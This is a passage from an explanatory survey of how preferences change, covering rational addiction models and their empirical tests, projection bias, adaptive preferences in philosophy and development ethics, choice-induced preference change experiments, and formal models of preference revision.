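| Craving side, (σ + 2δ)α_cs | 1.05 | 0.45 |
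| Harm side, −α_ss | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Potentially addictive? | Yes | No |
| B | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| λ | −0.36 | −0.45 |
| Effect of one more unit of stock on consumption | +0.14 | −0.25 |

The person craves the good equally in both columns, but with slow decay a heavy user faces a long future of mounting harm and cuts down. Craving is therefore necessary but not sufficient for addiction in this model.

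Greater impatience can also make the person a potential addict. With δ = 0.2, this happens if σ rises above 0.4. Becker and Murphy noted that having few years left to live can have the same effect as impatience. A person with 20 years to live who does not discount at all behaves roughly as if σ were 0.05, and one with two years to live as if it were 0.5. They allowed σ to take any value, so their "rational" addict can be someone who hardly considers next year, and they themselves asked whether such a person should be called rational.

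### Getting hooked and stopping suddenly

Maintaining a unit of stock takes δ units of consumption, which replace what decays. In the first column of the table, where B is positive, an extra unit of stock raises consumption by only 0.14. That is less than the δ = 0.5 needed to maintain it, so the stock drifts back to its old level and the steady state is stable.

If B is negative, the steady state is unstable. For example, with δ still at 0.5 and the two negative coefficients unchanged, raising σ to 0.5 and α_cs to 1.22 makes each extra unit of stock raise consumption by 0.53. Suppose the steady state is a stock of 10 and consumption of 5. Someone with a stock of 11 consumes 5.53 while only 5.5 decays, so their stock grows and they consume still more. Someone with a stock of 9 consumes 4.47 while 4.5 decays, so their stock shrinks and they drift towards giving up.

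Two people with the same tastes can therefore end up consuming very different amounts because one started at a slightly higher level. Becker and Murphy used this to explain why so few people smoke a little. If utility is not quite quadratic, heavy users level off at a high, stable amount, and consumption in the population clusters around that amount and zero. They thought alcohol followed this pattern less closely because many people can drink without becoming addicted.

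A temporary shock can also push someone across the unstable point. Becker and Murphy gave the example of soldiers who took drugs under the stress of the Vietnam War. Most stopped when they came home, but many did not. In the model, those who continued had built up a large enough stock of past consumption to keep taking drugs without the stress.

When the link between present and past consumption is stronger still, consumption jumps at a critical level of the stock. A smoker just above that level expects to keep smoking, so a cigarette now is more worthwhile because it feeds a lasting habit. A smoker just below it expects to be free of the habit soon, and each cigarette makes that harder. A small event, such as a price rise, can move someone across the critical level and switch their best plan from heavy smoking to none. Quitting abruptly is painful in the short run, but in the model it is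 still the best way to end a strong addiction.

So stopping "cold turkey" does not prove a weak will. Becker and Murphy went further and argued that people who say they want to quit but can't have not yet found an easy enough way to do it, much like single people who say they want to marry. This is less convincing, because it explains why someone would try nicotine gum, which makes abstaining easier, but not why someone would promise to tear up a dollar bill for every cigarette over a daily limit, which only makes smoking worse. A person already carrying out their own best plan would have no reason to make that promise.

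### Predictions about prices

Economists can test the theory's predictions using data on prices. After a permanent price rise, a smoker cuts down at once. The stock then falls, which reduces the craving, so they cut down further. With the numbers in the table and δ = 0.5, the long-run response is 1.38 times the immediate one. When δ = 0.2, however, the smoker partly relapses, and the long-run response is only 0.44 times the immediate one.

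In 1977 Becker and Stigler expected taxes to have little effect on addicts' use of harmful goods, but in 1988 Becker and Murphy concluded that long-run demand for addictive goods tends to be more sensitive to price than demand for other goods. Both papers assumed stable tastes. They reached different conclusions because they made different assumptions about the effects of past use, which supports Bradley's complaint that the explanations depend mostly on those assumptions.

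A future price rise should also reduce smoking now. A smoker who learns that cigarettes will cost more next year expects to smoke less then, and so has reason to start reducing the stock now. Pollak's naive coffee drinker, who never thinks about next week's habit, would not react until the price changed. This difference became the standard test for telling the two models apart.

Becker and Murphy pointed first to smokers' response to health news. By one estimate they cited, cigarette consumption per head eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report was 34 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 also fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although the worst consequences for them were decades away. This is good evidence that many smokers think about the future, but it doesn't show whether they stick to their plans.

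Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, then tested the price predictions with cigarette sales in US states from 1955 to 1985. They estimated an equation of this kind:

$$c_t = a_0 + a_1 c_{t-1} + a_2 p_t + a_3 c_{t+1}$$

If smoking is a naive habit, a_3, the coefficient on next year's smoking, should be zero, because next year's smoking has no influence on this year's. Consumption in different years can move together for other reasons, so the study used past and future prices and taxes to isolate the part of past and future consumption that prices explain. Both past and future consumption mattered, and the long-run response to price was almost twice the short-run response.

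*Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) reports an earlier test on individual adults from a national health survey. They too seemed to look ahead, but younger and less educated people looked ahead much less. An average for all smokers can hide a group who plan very little, and teenagers, who are deciding whether to start, may belong to that group.

### Announced taxes and a rival explanation

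Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, doubted that the evidence from sales showed any planning. Of 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996, legislators had enacted only 8 a year or more in advance, so smokers would have needed remarkable foresight to react to next year's price. A simpler possible explanation was that taxes rose in states where smoking was already declining. When Gruber and Koszegi allowed each state its own trend, the effect of future prices became statistically indistinguishable from zero.

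A better test used cigarette tax rises that states had announced but not yet introduced. Sales figures were misleading because people stockpiled before the tax went up. In California, a 25-cent increase became public in November 1988 and took effect in January. Sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell back to about 6.

So Gruber and Koszegi turned to birth certificates, which recorded how much mothers smoked. With around 4 million births a year, they could follow smoking month by month in almost every state from 1989 to 1996. Mothers smoked less once a tax rise had been announced, before it took effect. When the researchers allowed for state trends, the effect was still about 80 per cent of its original size. New mothers are unusual in having a strong extra reason to quit, but this is much better evidence that smokers look ahead.

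Smokers who cut down when they hear of a coming tax are not necessarily following a consistent plan. Gruber and Koszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model and found that present-biased smokers would also cut down, because they expect to smoke less later and that makes smoking now less attractive. Comparing reactions to taxes one month away and two months away could in principle distinguish the two models, but the data were too imprecise.

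Other evidence favours present bias. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said that they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Expectations did not predict quitting among those who smoked more than a pack a day. Of those who had expected to stop, 74 per cent were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of those who had expected to carry on. A defender of Becker and Murphy could reply that people learn from experience how hard quitting is, but smokers who have failed many times keep making the same forecast.

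### Addicted to milk

*An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied the standard equation to Canadian data on ordinary foods. By the equation's criteria, milk, eggs and oranges were rationally addictive, and milk was more addictive than cigarettes.

If the amount of milk a country drinks depends on how many children it has, which changes slowly, then last year's and next year's consumption both help to predict this year's, even if nobody craves milk or plans a milk habit. In simulations, Auld and Grootendorst found that false positives for rational addiction were likely whenever consumption changed slowly, and when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. They concluded that researchers will often be unable to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence using national or regional totals.

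Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, argued that the fault lay in the equation used to test the theory, not in the theory itself. The consumer's best plan satisfies that equation, but so do infinitely many other paths, and on almost all of them consumption eventually explodes. This makes the statistical estimates unreliable. Dragone and Raggi instead used an equation that describes only the best plan. In it, current consumption depends on past consumption and on past, present and future prices, but not on future consumption. When they simulated consumers with no addiction, the new test correctly found none. On the same Canadian data, milk, eggs and oranges no longer appeared addictive, while cigarettes still did.

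This reconciles the theory with an awkward result, but a positive finding is still hard to interpret. Dragone and Raggi count a reaction to future prices, in either direction, as evidence of looking ahead, so a smoker who merely stockpiles before a price rise would pass their test, as would a present-biased smoker.

### Experiments that create habits

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating a habit themselves. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022), in *Rational Habit Formation*, gave households in West Bengal soap dispensers with hidden sensors that recorded when people used them. They chose some households at random to receive feedback on their handwashing or payment for it. Both led people to wash their hands more, even after the feedback and payments stopped. Because the choice was random, slowly changing differences between households could not explain the lasting effect.

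The researchers also told some households in advance that monitoring was coming. These households began to wash more before it started, as Becker and Murphy's model predicts for people who know they are building a habit. This was, however, a beneficial habit that takes effort to acquire.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, studied a habit that people acquire without trying. They recruited about 2,000 Americans with Android phones and paid a random group to spend less time on social media, browsers and video for three weeks. That group cut its use by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, its members still used these apps 19 minutes a day less than the others for the first three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three. Their use stayed lower because it depended partly on their past use, which the payments had reduced.

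Another randomly chosen group received an optional tool for setting limits on their own future screen time. They reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, with no money involved. People who were already following their best plan would not have needed the limits. Participants also seemed to pay little attention to how today's use would affect tomorrow's. Allcott and colleagues used a model that combined habit with present bias, and estimated that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of social media use.

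Unlike the effect of the limits, that percentage depends on the model. The contrast with handwashing is also plausible, because parents who put soap by the door think of themselves as forming a habit, while few people open an app with next month's cravings in mind.

### Misjudging future tastes

People can also go wrong without any present bias, if they misjudge how much their tastes will change. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, proposed that people understand the direction of a change but underestimate its size. Let s′ be a person's state now, such as their hunger or habit stock, and s their state at some later time. Their prediction of how much they will then enjoy consuming c is

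$$\tilde u(c,s\mid s') = (1-b)\,u(c,s) + b\,u(c,s')$$

The number b, between 0 and 1, measures the bias. At 0 the prediction is correct, and at 1 the person expects to feel exactly as they do today. A familiar example is someone who shops for the week while hungry and buys too much.

Someone who has never smoked feels no discomfort on a day without cigarettes, but after a year of smoking they would feel a discomfort of 10. If b = 0.5, they predict a discomfort of 5. They think the benefits to their health and finances make quitting worthwhile if the discomfort is below 7, so they start smoking and plan to stop after a year. When the year is up, the discomfort is 10 and they keep smoking. This is the potential addict from Hammond's example, but here they underestimate the discomfort of quitting rather than generally failing to think ahead. Present bias would also lead them to plan to quit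 and then keep smoking, so we cannot tell from the failed predictions of high-school smokers which of the two was responsible.

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, tested the idea on mail orders of winter clothing. If people judge their future need for a coat by how cold they feel today, those who order on unusually cold days should regret it more often. Customers were about 4 per cent more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30 degrees Fahrenheit lower on the day they ordered it. The effect is small, and weather is simpler than addiction. But buyers of winter coats have lived through many winters, while someone trying a first cigarette has no experience of being a smoker.

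### When choices show what is good for the chooser

If addicts follow a consistent plan based on accurate forecasts, their choices are a good guide to what benefits them. Stigler and Becker said that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the consequences would be worse off if someone stopped them from using it. Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy answered that misery often drives people to addiction, and that they would be even more miserable without the drug. On this view, the only reason for a government to tax cigarettes is the harm that smokers do to others.

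Even a consistent plan gives priority to how a person weighs their life at one moment. A 20-year-old who discounts the future may choose a lifetime of smoking, correctly foresee the damaged lungs, and never change the plan. Gruber and Koszegi note that the same person at 40 might dislike the result, since their 20 years of pleasure are over and the damage remains. If the 40-year-old keeps smoking, that shows only that smoking is their best option from that point on.

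When people have present bias, today's choice is a poor guide to what they want, because it conflicts with what they want for every other day. Gruber and Koszegi calculated a tax to correct for this. They assumed a mild bias, in which people count everything after the present month at 90 per cent of its value, and the only harm they included was earlier death, at seven minutes of life lost per cigarette. The tax came to at least a dollar a pack, on top of any tax justified by harm to others.

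To get that figure they had to judge smokers by their long-run preferences, a kind of choice Strotz thought economists could not justify. But they also showed that a small tax, with the proceeds returned to smokers, can make a sophisticated smoker better off by the preferences the smoker has at every date. Today's self loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less, and gains because all the later selves smoke less too. Economists have to choose between the selves only when a larger tax helps some at the expense of others.

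Misprediction needs a different remedy. Sophisticated people with present bias want limits and will sometimes pay for them. People who underestimate how their tastes will change see no need for limits, so their lack of interest doesn't show that they are choosing well. Purchases alone rarely show which kind of person someone is. It helps more to ask people what they expect to be doing in a year, check later whether they were right, and see whether they accept a limit when offered one.

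## The 1980s onwards: preferences that adapt to what is available

Smokers and coffee drinkers come to want more of what they have had, but people can also stop wanting what they cannot get. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox fails to reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fox as his model of an adaptive preference, a preference that a person forms or changes because of limits on what they can have.

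In *Sour grapes* (1982), Elster criticized utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much welfare as possible. Many utilitarians measure welfare by how far people get what they want. By that measure, keeping the grapes from the fox in the fable does him no harm, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he won't get them. Elster asked why a society should choose between options based on what people want, when what they want may depend on the options they have. In a town that has never had a library, for example, few residents may ask for one.

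Aesop's fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour, and one bite would correct him. If he had instead lost his appetite for grapes, that would be a fundamental preference change, which is the harder case because there is no false belief to correct.

### Unconscious adaptation and character planning

Elster did not object to every preference that fits a person's circumstances. Suppose two runners injure their knees and can never run again. One gradually comes to feel, without noticing the change, that running was always dull. The other knows what she has lost, decides that pining for it will make her miserable, and sets out to become a keen swimmer. Both end up content, but Elster would distrust the first runner's preference, because an unconscious process produced it to relieve frustration. The second runner is doing what he called character planning, which Stoics and Buddhists have long recommended.

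He also thought that unconscious adaptation usually makes people think less of what they can't have, while people who plan their own character usually try to think more of what they can have. Learning differs from both. Someone who moves to the country because they can't afford the city may come to love the quiet. If they would move back as soon as rents fell, they have probably only adapted. If they would stay, they may have learned something about what they like, though habit could also keep them there.

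For Elster, an adapted preference is faulty because of how it formed. This test is hard to apply, because people cannot report a process they did not notice. It may also rule out too many preferences, such as the love of food one grew up with, which few people chose. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that we can satisfy a preference by changing the world or by changing the preference, and that the second sometimes seems right. For example, a friend who helps you get over a hopeless infatuation is changing what you want. A utilitarian has to explain why this is kind but teaching poor people to want less is not.

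### Contentment in bad conditions

The economist Amartya Sen was concerned about people who adapt to hardship. He cited a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3 per cent of the widows did. Sen thought this was because the widows had learned to expect little and not to complain, not because they were so much healthier.

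The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described other Indian cases in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001). Women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh had poor food and no reliable clean water, but they did not think of themselves as malnourished until a government programme showed them how other people lived. They mainly lacked information. Another woman, Vasanti, stayed for years with a violent husband. Unlike the first group, she knew that she was suffering, but she regarded the abuse as part of a woman's lot and did not think she was entitled to anything better.

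Sen and Nussbaum proposed judging people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Examples include eating well, reading and leaving the house safely. A capability is an opportunity that a person may decline. Someone who fasts for religious reasons has the capability to eat well, and a starving person does not, even if both are equally hungry. A government that followed this approach would make sure everyone could get food and schooling, whether or not they had asked for them, and would leave adults free to refuse.

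On this view, an adapted preference is faulty in its content because the person settles for less than a decent life. Someone must then decide what a decent life includes. Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities for every society, while Sen preferred to leave the choice to public discussion. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, notes that the approach sometimes turns back into a theory of satisfied desires, which brings back the problem of adaptation. Deprived people who are asked which capabilities matter may leave out the ones they have stopped hoping for, but planners who don't ask them risk treating them as unable to judge their own lives.

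### When an adapted preference deserves respect

*In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argued that philosophers had dismissed too many adapted preferences as irrational. Everyone forms preferences partly in response to what is possible. A teenager who is too short for professional basketball and comes to love coaching has adapted her preferences, but it would be odd to call her irrational or to tell her to keep wanting to play professionally.

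An adapted preference fails Bruckner's test if the person would not endorse it on reflection. The would-be player can think about her love of coaching, including how it began, and still approve of it. The fox would probably not endorse its opinion of the grapes after thinking about how it came to hold it.

It is hard to say how much reflection the test requires. Some reflection is not enough, because people can reflect and still endorse circular preferences, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding for anyone. The test also has a problem in the cases that worried Nussbaum. Vasanti would have reflected on her marriage using the same beliefs about a woman's lot that had led her to accept it, so she might well have endorsed staying.

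Serene Khader looked for a way to criticise such preferences without treating the people who hold them as incapable of judging. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she uses the term more narrowly. According to the book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the preference must be inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person must have formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we must believe that they might change it if they examined it and had better conditions. Khader deliberately did not say that bad conditions cause the preference, because she did not want to portray people as mere products of their circumstances.

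She also described three mistakes that outsiders make: they treat a choice between bad options as evidence of what someone really wants, they overlook the trade-offs that other people impose, and they mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. For example, a woman whose husband could have HIV may agree to unprotected sex because, if she refuses, she might lose his income or he might attack her. She still cares about her health, but she has to trade off the risk of infection against these other dangers.

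According to Khader, people who adapt their preferences usually do so selectively. A woman who thinks it right to eat last may still fight to send her daughter to school, and someone who wants to help can start from there. Khader wanted aid workers to begin with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and work out the details with the people concerned. She admitted that people who still do not want to flourish after such a discussion are a difficult case for her approach.

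Khader denied that adapted preferences show a lack of autonomy, partly because that diagnosis would encourage outsiders to tell people to abandon their values. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to this, one of her main arguments, because a diagnosis can be correct even if acting on it would be disrespectful. The reviewer also asks why a sensible choice made in bad conditions should count as an adapted preference, since the preference may be fine and the conditions need to change. If the women in these examples would gladly take a better option, then many supposed cases of adaptation are only cases of having no better option, and the problem is less common than it seems.

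### Preferences that lean towards the present

Von Weizsäcker instead needed adaptive preferences to rule out cycles in his long-run preferences, which rank one way of life above another if a series of improvements leads from the second to the first. If such a series could lead back to its start, a way of life could rank above itself, and the ranking would be useless.

Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, writes ρ(x) for the preferences that a person settles into after living with x for long enough. He calls preferences adaptive if, for any x and y,

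$$y \succ_{\rho(x)} x \;\Rightarrow\; y \succ_{\rho(y)} x$$

and if the same holds for "likes at least as much". In words, someone who is used to x and would rather have y will still rather have y once they are used to it. His example is a person in Berlin who would prefer to live in Paris, and who will still prefer Paris after moving there. People who prefer whichever city they live in also fit the definition, and so do people whose preferences never change.

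The definition rules out two-step cycles. The Berliner moves to Paris, gets used to it and still prefers it, so moving back would not be an improvement. Someone who grows bored wherever they live does not fit the definition. They could move back and forth between the two cities forever, and each move would seem an improvement.

However, the definition is not enough when there are three options. The following rankings come from an example by von Weizsäcker, with cities instead of his baskets of goods.

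| Used to living in | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Paris | Berlin | Rome |
| Paris | Rome | Paris | Berlin |
| Rome | Berlin | Rome | Paris |

Every pair of cities satisfies the definition. For instance, the person prefers Paris to Berlin whether they are used to Berlin or to Paris. Yet they would move from Berlin to Paris, then to Rome, then back to Berlin, and each move would seem to them an improvement.

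Von Weizsäcker gives a short proof that this cannot happen if we also assume that a way of life has its highest utility for someone who is used to it. Here is a set of utilities that meets this condition.

| Used to living in | Utility of Berlin | Utility of Paris | Utility of Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Paris | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Rome | 2 | 6 | 11 |

1. A person used to Berlin gets 5 from living there and would get 6 from Paris, so they move.
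2. As they get used to Paris, its utility rises from 6 to 8.
3. Rome would now give them 9, so they move again.
4. As they get used to Rome, its utility rises from 9 to 11.

Each move raises their utility, and getting used to the new city can only raise it further or leave it the same. To complete the circle, they would have to get more than 11 from Berlin, but even someone used to Berlin, who values it most, gets only 5. The same reasoning works for any number of steps. It also shows that no utilities that meet the condition could produce the circular rankings in the first table, because the utility of Berlin to someone used to Berlin would have to be greater than itself.

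This person would never have moved straight from Berlin to Rome, which was worth only 4 to them at the start. They got there because living in Paris changed their tastes.

The short proof compares utilities across different tastes, and von Weizsäcker had written in 2005 that such comparisons have no economic meaning. His more general theorem avoids them. It applies to goods whose quantities can vary smoothly. It assumes, among other things, that if a person can get from x to z through y, with each step an improvement, they can also get there through some mixture of x and z, because people who resist change should not need a detour through y. This is plausible for coffee and tea, but nobody has shown that it holds for tastes in general.

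Von Weizsäcker regards adaptation as good for progress. An entrepreneur can introduce something that most people would have voted against but may be glad of once they have it. But his definition also implies that approval after a change is weak evidence in its favour. Everyone who would have welcomed the change beforehand will approve of it afterwards, but so may some people who would have refused it.

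### Whether choosing something makes people like it more

In a comment on von Weizsäcker's work, Vanberg objected to the assumption of adaptive preferences but still thought it was partly true, because most people tend to value what they have chosen before. In a 2024 book, von Weizsäcker argues that much of behavioural economics fits the assumption. Psychologists have studied one part of it since 1956, namely how choosing something affects people's preferences.

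In that year Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of household products, let them choose between two they had rated about equally, and then asked them to rate the products again. Ratings rose for the chosen product and fell for the rejected one, an effect psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. Most of them explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Someone who has turned down a good toaster can ease that discomfort by deciding the toaster was not very good.

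*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that Brehm's design can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change, because ratings and rankings are imprecise and a later choice gives extra information about what the person liked all along.

Suppose 100 people rank some pictures and each of them puts picture A two places above picture B. Offered one of the two, 75 choose A and 25 choose B, which is a typical proportion of reversals. Those who choose B probably never liked A much more, so their rankings should differ from the others' when everyone ranks the pictures again. Say the people who chose A now put it three places above B on average, and the people who chose B now put B one place above A. The average gap across all 100 is still two places in A's favour:

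$$\frac{75 \times 3 + 25 \times (-1)}{100} = 2$$

But in the first group the chosen picture has gained one place on the rejected one, and in the second group it has gained three. The average spreading is therefore (75 × 1 + 25 × 3)/100 = 1.5 places, although nobody has changed their mind.

The same problem affected an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. A child who seemed to like three stickers equally chose between two of them, then between the rejected one and the third. The children took the rejected sticker only 37 per cent of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting it had made them like it less. Chen and Risen pointed out that a child who picks sticker A over B has probably always ranked the three as ABC, ACB or CAB. In two of those three orders C is above B, so a child with stable tastes should take B over C about a third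 of the time.

Chen and Risen then separated the two explanations by changing whether students chose before or after the second ranking. They asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints. Half of the students chose between their 7th and 9th prints before ranking all 15 again, as in Brehm's design. The other half ranked all 15 again before choosing. Spreading was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. The choice could not have caused the spreading in the second group, because those students chose only after both rankings. In a further experiment, 100 students were sure of getting the print they chose, which should produce more dissonance. Spreading was 1.94 places when they chose first and 0.94 when they chose last. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

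In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is wrong as stated but holds in a particular case. Chen and Risen's experiments do not depend on the theorem, and they show that spreading can occur before any choice. Researchers have since designed studies that control for this.

One method is to prevent existing preferences from guiding the choice. Sharot and colleagues (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had people rate holiday destinations and then choose between pairs they could not consciously see. The participants believed they were choosing, but a computer had picked the outcome at random. Afterwards, they still gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen. When the computer chose openly, their ratings did not change in this way. Johansson and colleagues (2013) used a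 card trick to convince people that they had chosen a face they had rejected, and found that this affected their later preferences.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, combined studies that corrected for the flaw and found an average effect of d = 0.26, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined a much larger set of 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of d = 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that unpublished studies with null results explained the effect. So choosing seems to change liking by a small to moderate amount. The change may also last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports an experiment in which it still showed in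 ratings of holiday destinations three years later, but only if people had made the choice themselves.

Not every kind of choice changes preferences. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) offered people lotteries for real money. In the first stage, each person faced eight pairs in which one lottery was plainly better. The researchers randomly made the lottery they planned to test again either the better or the worse one, so they controlled what people chose without deceiving them. In the second stage, people chose between each of these lotteries and a new one that was better in some ways and worse in others. The 586 people in the analysis picked the earlier lottery an average of 6.05 times out of 8 if they had chosen it before and 6.02 times if they had rejected it. The earlier choice made no difference when it was obvious and the options were precisely described.

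That result is compatible with dissonance, since nobody has reason to regret turning down a plainly worse lottery. But dissonance may not explain the other studies. Lee and Holyoak (2023) treat spreading as a refinement of value, in which people faced with a hard choice think more carefully about the options and form a better idea of how much they like each one. If so, some of the change is closer to learning than to a new taste. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* also casts doubt on the evidence for dissonance from a different design, in which people write essays against their own views.

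### Content because the alternatives are gone

Dana works in a shop and hopes to train as a nurse. Her town closes its only evening college. Two years later she says she is happy at the shop and would not want to be a nurse. Someone who measured her welfare only by her present preferences would conclude that the closure no longer harms her.

Elster would ask how she came to feel this way. If nursing simply lost its appeal once she could not have it, her contentment is weak evidence about whether the closure was a loss. If she faced the disappointment and deliberately built a life she could enjoy, he would take her present preference seriously.

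For Sen and Nussbaum, Dana has lost an opportunity, regardless of how she feels about it. Reopening the college would restore the opportunity even if she never enrolled. Khader would probably not count Dana's preference as adaptive, provided the shop pays enough to live on, because a shop worker can flourish. Khader would ask Dana whether she really prefers the shop or is making the best of what is left.

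If Dana thinks it over and finds that she values her colleagues and her free evenings, Bruckner would say that her preference is rational and worth pursuing. That judgement is about how she should live now, and it does not excuse the council for closing the college, because the closure may still have deprived her of a better life.

Von Weizsäcker's definition allows for Dana's contentment, since people tend to favour the situation they are in. But the closure was a change for the worse by the preferences she had at the time. To compare the two lives, he would ask whether she could get from the shop to nursing through a series of steps that she would welcome. She might enjoy a first-aid course, then volunteer at a clinic, then want to train. If so, nursing ranks higher for her. This test has a weakness, because Pollak's smoker also welcomed every step.

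The experiments on choice don't explain why Dana lost interest. Ratings changed when people believed they had made the choice themselves, but in her case the council made it. The most informative test would be to reopen the college and see whether she becomes interested again. Elster's way of telling adaptation from learning and Khader's third condition both depend on what people want when their options improve. A council or an AI system that had narrowed someone's options could not find this out by asking how satisfied the person is while those options are still missing.

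## 1984 to 2024: models of how a preference is revised

If Dana's college reopens and she comes to prefer nursing to the shop again, some of her other preferences may have to change to keep her ranking consistent. Philosophers and logicians have built models of such revisions, which Strohmaier and Messerli sort into two groups. Input-assimilation models take one changed preference as given and determine how the rest of the ranking should adjust. Sources-of-change models are meant to explain why a preference changes at all.

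### Changing as little as possible

Hansson (1995), in *Changes in Preference*, distinguished four kinds of change. In a revision, a person acquires a preference, such as preferring A to B. In a contraction, they lose a preference without necessarily acquiring the opposite one. In an addition, a new alternative enters the ranking, as when a restaurant opens, and in a subtraction, an alternative drops out.

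Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, illustrates revision with a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying the menus again, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Three rankings without ties are consistent with her new preference.

| New ranking, best first | Comparisons that reverse | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | Afghan–Chinese, Afghan–Bangladeshi | 2 |
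| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | Afghan–Chinese, Bangladeshi–Chinese | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | All three | 3 |

Hansson's rule is to choose the ranking that differs least from the old one. He writes a ranking as a set R of ordered pairs, with the better alternative first in each pair, and counts the pairs that appear in only one of the two sets:

$$d(R,R') = |R\setminus R'| + |R'\setminus R|$$

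Each reversed comparison counts twice, so the distances are 4, 4 and 6. The rule excludes the complete reversal but leaves a tie between the other two rankings. To break ties, Hansson lets the modeller mark some alternatives as loosened, and comparisons that involve them change first. If a terrible Afghan meal caused the change, Afghan food is loosened and the diner keeps Bangladeshi above Chinese. If a wonderful Chinese meal caused it, she keeps Afghan above Bangladeshi. The ranking does not show which meal caused the change, so the modeller has to know that separately.

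Grüne-Yanoff defends the rule of least change by arguing that revising preferences takes effort, that existing preferences store the results of thinking a person may have forgotten, and that long-term plans would be impossible if preferences shifted needlessly. These are reasons for a rational person to follow the rule, but people may not follow it in practice.

Sometimes a larger change makes more sense. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants have similar chefs, the diner's reason for turning against one may also count against the other, and she should probably reverse her whole ranking. Grüne-Yanoff calls such a reason a defeater and admits that Hansson's model does not easily handle it.

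### Updating desires along with beliefs

Hansson's model covers rankings without probabilities. Richard Bradley's *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007) instead builds on Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had extended that rule to uncertain evidence. Bradley extended it further to desires, and treated a change of preference as a judgement a person makes, much as they make up their mind about a fact.

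In this model every proposition has a probability p and a desirability v, which is roughly how much the person would welcome its being true. Suppose something changes the person's attitudes to a set of possibilities A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. As Grüne-Yanoff sets out the rule, the new probability and desirability of any other proposition X are

$$p^*(X)=\sum_i p(X\mid A_i)\,p^*(A_i)$$

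$$v^*(X)=\sum_i \left[v(XA_i)+v^*(A_i)-v(A_i)\right]p^*(A_i\mid X)$$

The stars mark new values, p(X | A_i) is the probability of X if A_i is true, and XA_i means that X and A_i are both true. For each A_i, the second equation adjusts the old desirability of XA_i by the change in how much the person likes A_i, then averages the results using the new probabilities.

Ana values a dry walk at 10 and a wet one at 2, and the chance of rain is 50 per cent. A café on the hill opens on 80 per cent of dry days and 20 per cent of wet ones. She doesn't want anything from the café, but she would welcome the news that it is open, because that is evidence of a dry day. Her attitude to that news changes if the chance of rain rises to 80 per cent, if her value for a dry walk falls to 6, or both.

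| What changes | Chance the café is open | Chance of a dry walk if it is open | Desirability of its being open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| Forecast only | 0.32 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Taste only | 0.50 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Both | 0.32 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

When only tastes change, the second equation simplifies to

$$v^*(X)=v(X)+\sum_i\left[v^*(A_i)-v(A_i)\right]p(A_i\mid X)$$

Ana now likes dry walks 4 points less. If the café is open, her walk will be dry with probability 0.8, so the desirability of an open café falls by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points, from 8.4 to 5.2.

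The rule applies only if the change does not affect the person's preferences within each possibility. If Ana also starts to care about coffee on dry days, the modeller has to divide the possibilities more finely, into dry days with coffee and dry days without. Grüne-Yanoff notes that, with a suitable division, the equations can represent a move from any set of beliefs and desires to any other. They describe how a change spreads, but by themselves they rule out almost no changes.

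### Grüne-Yanoff's criticism of Bradley

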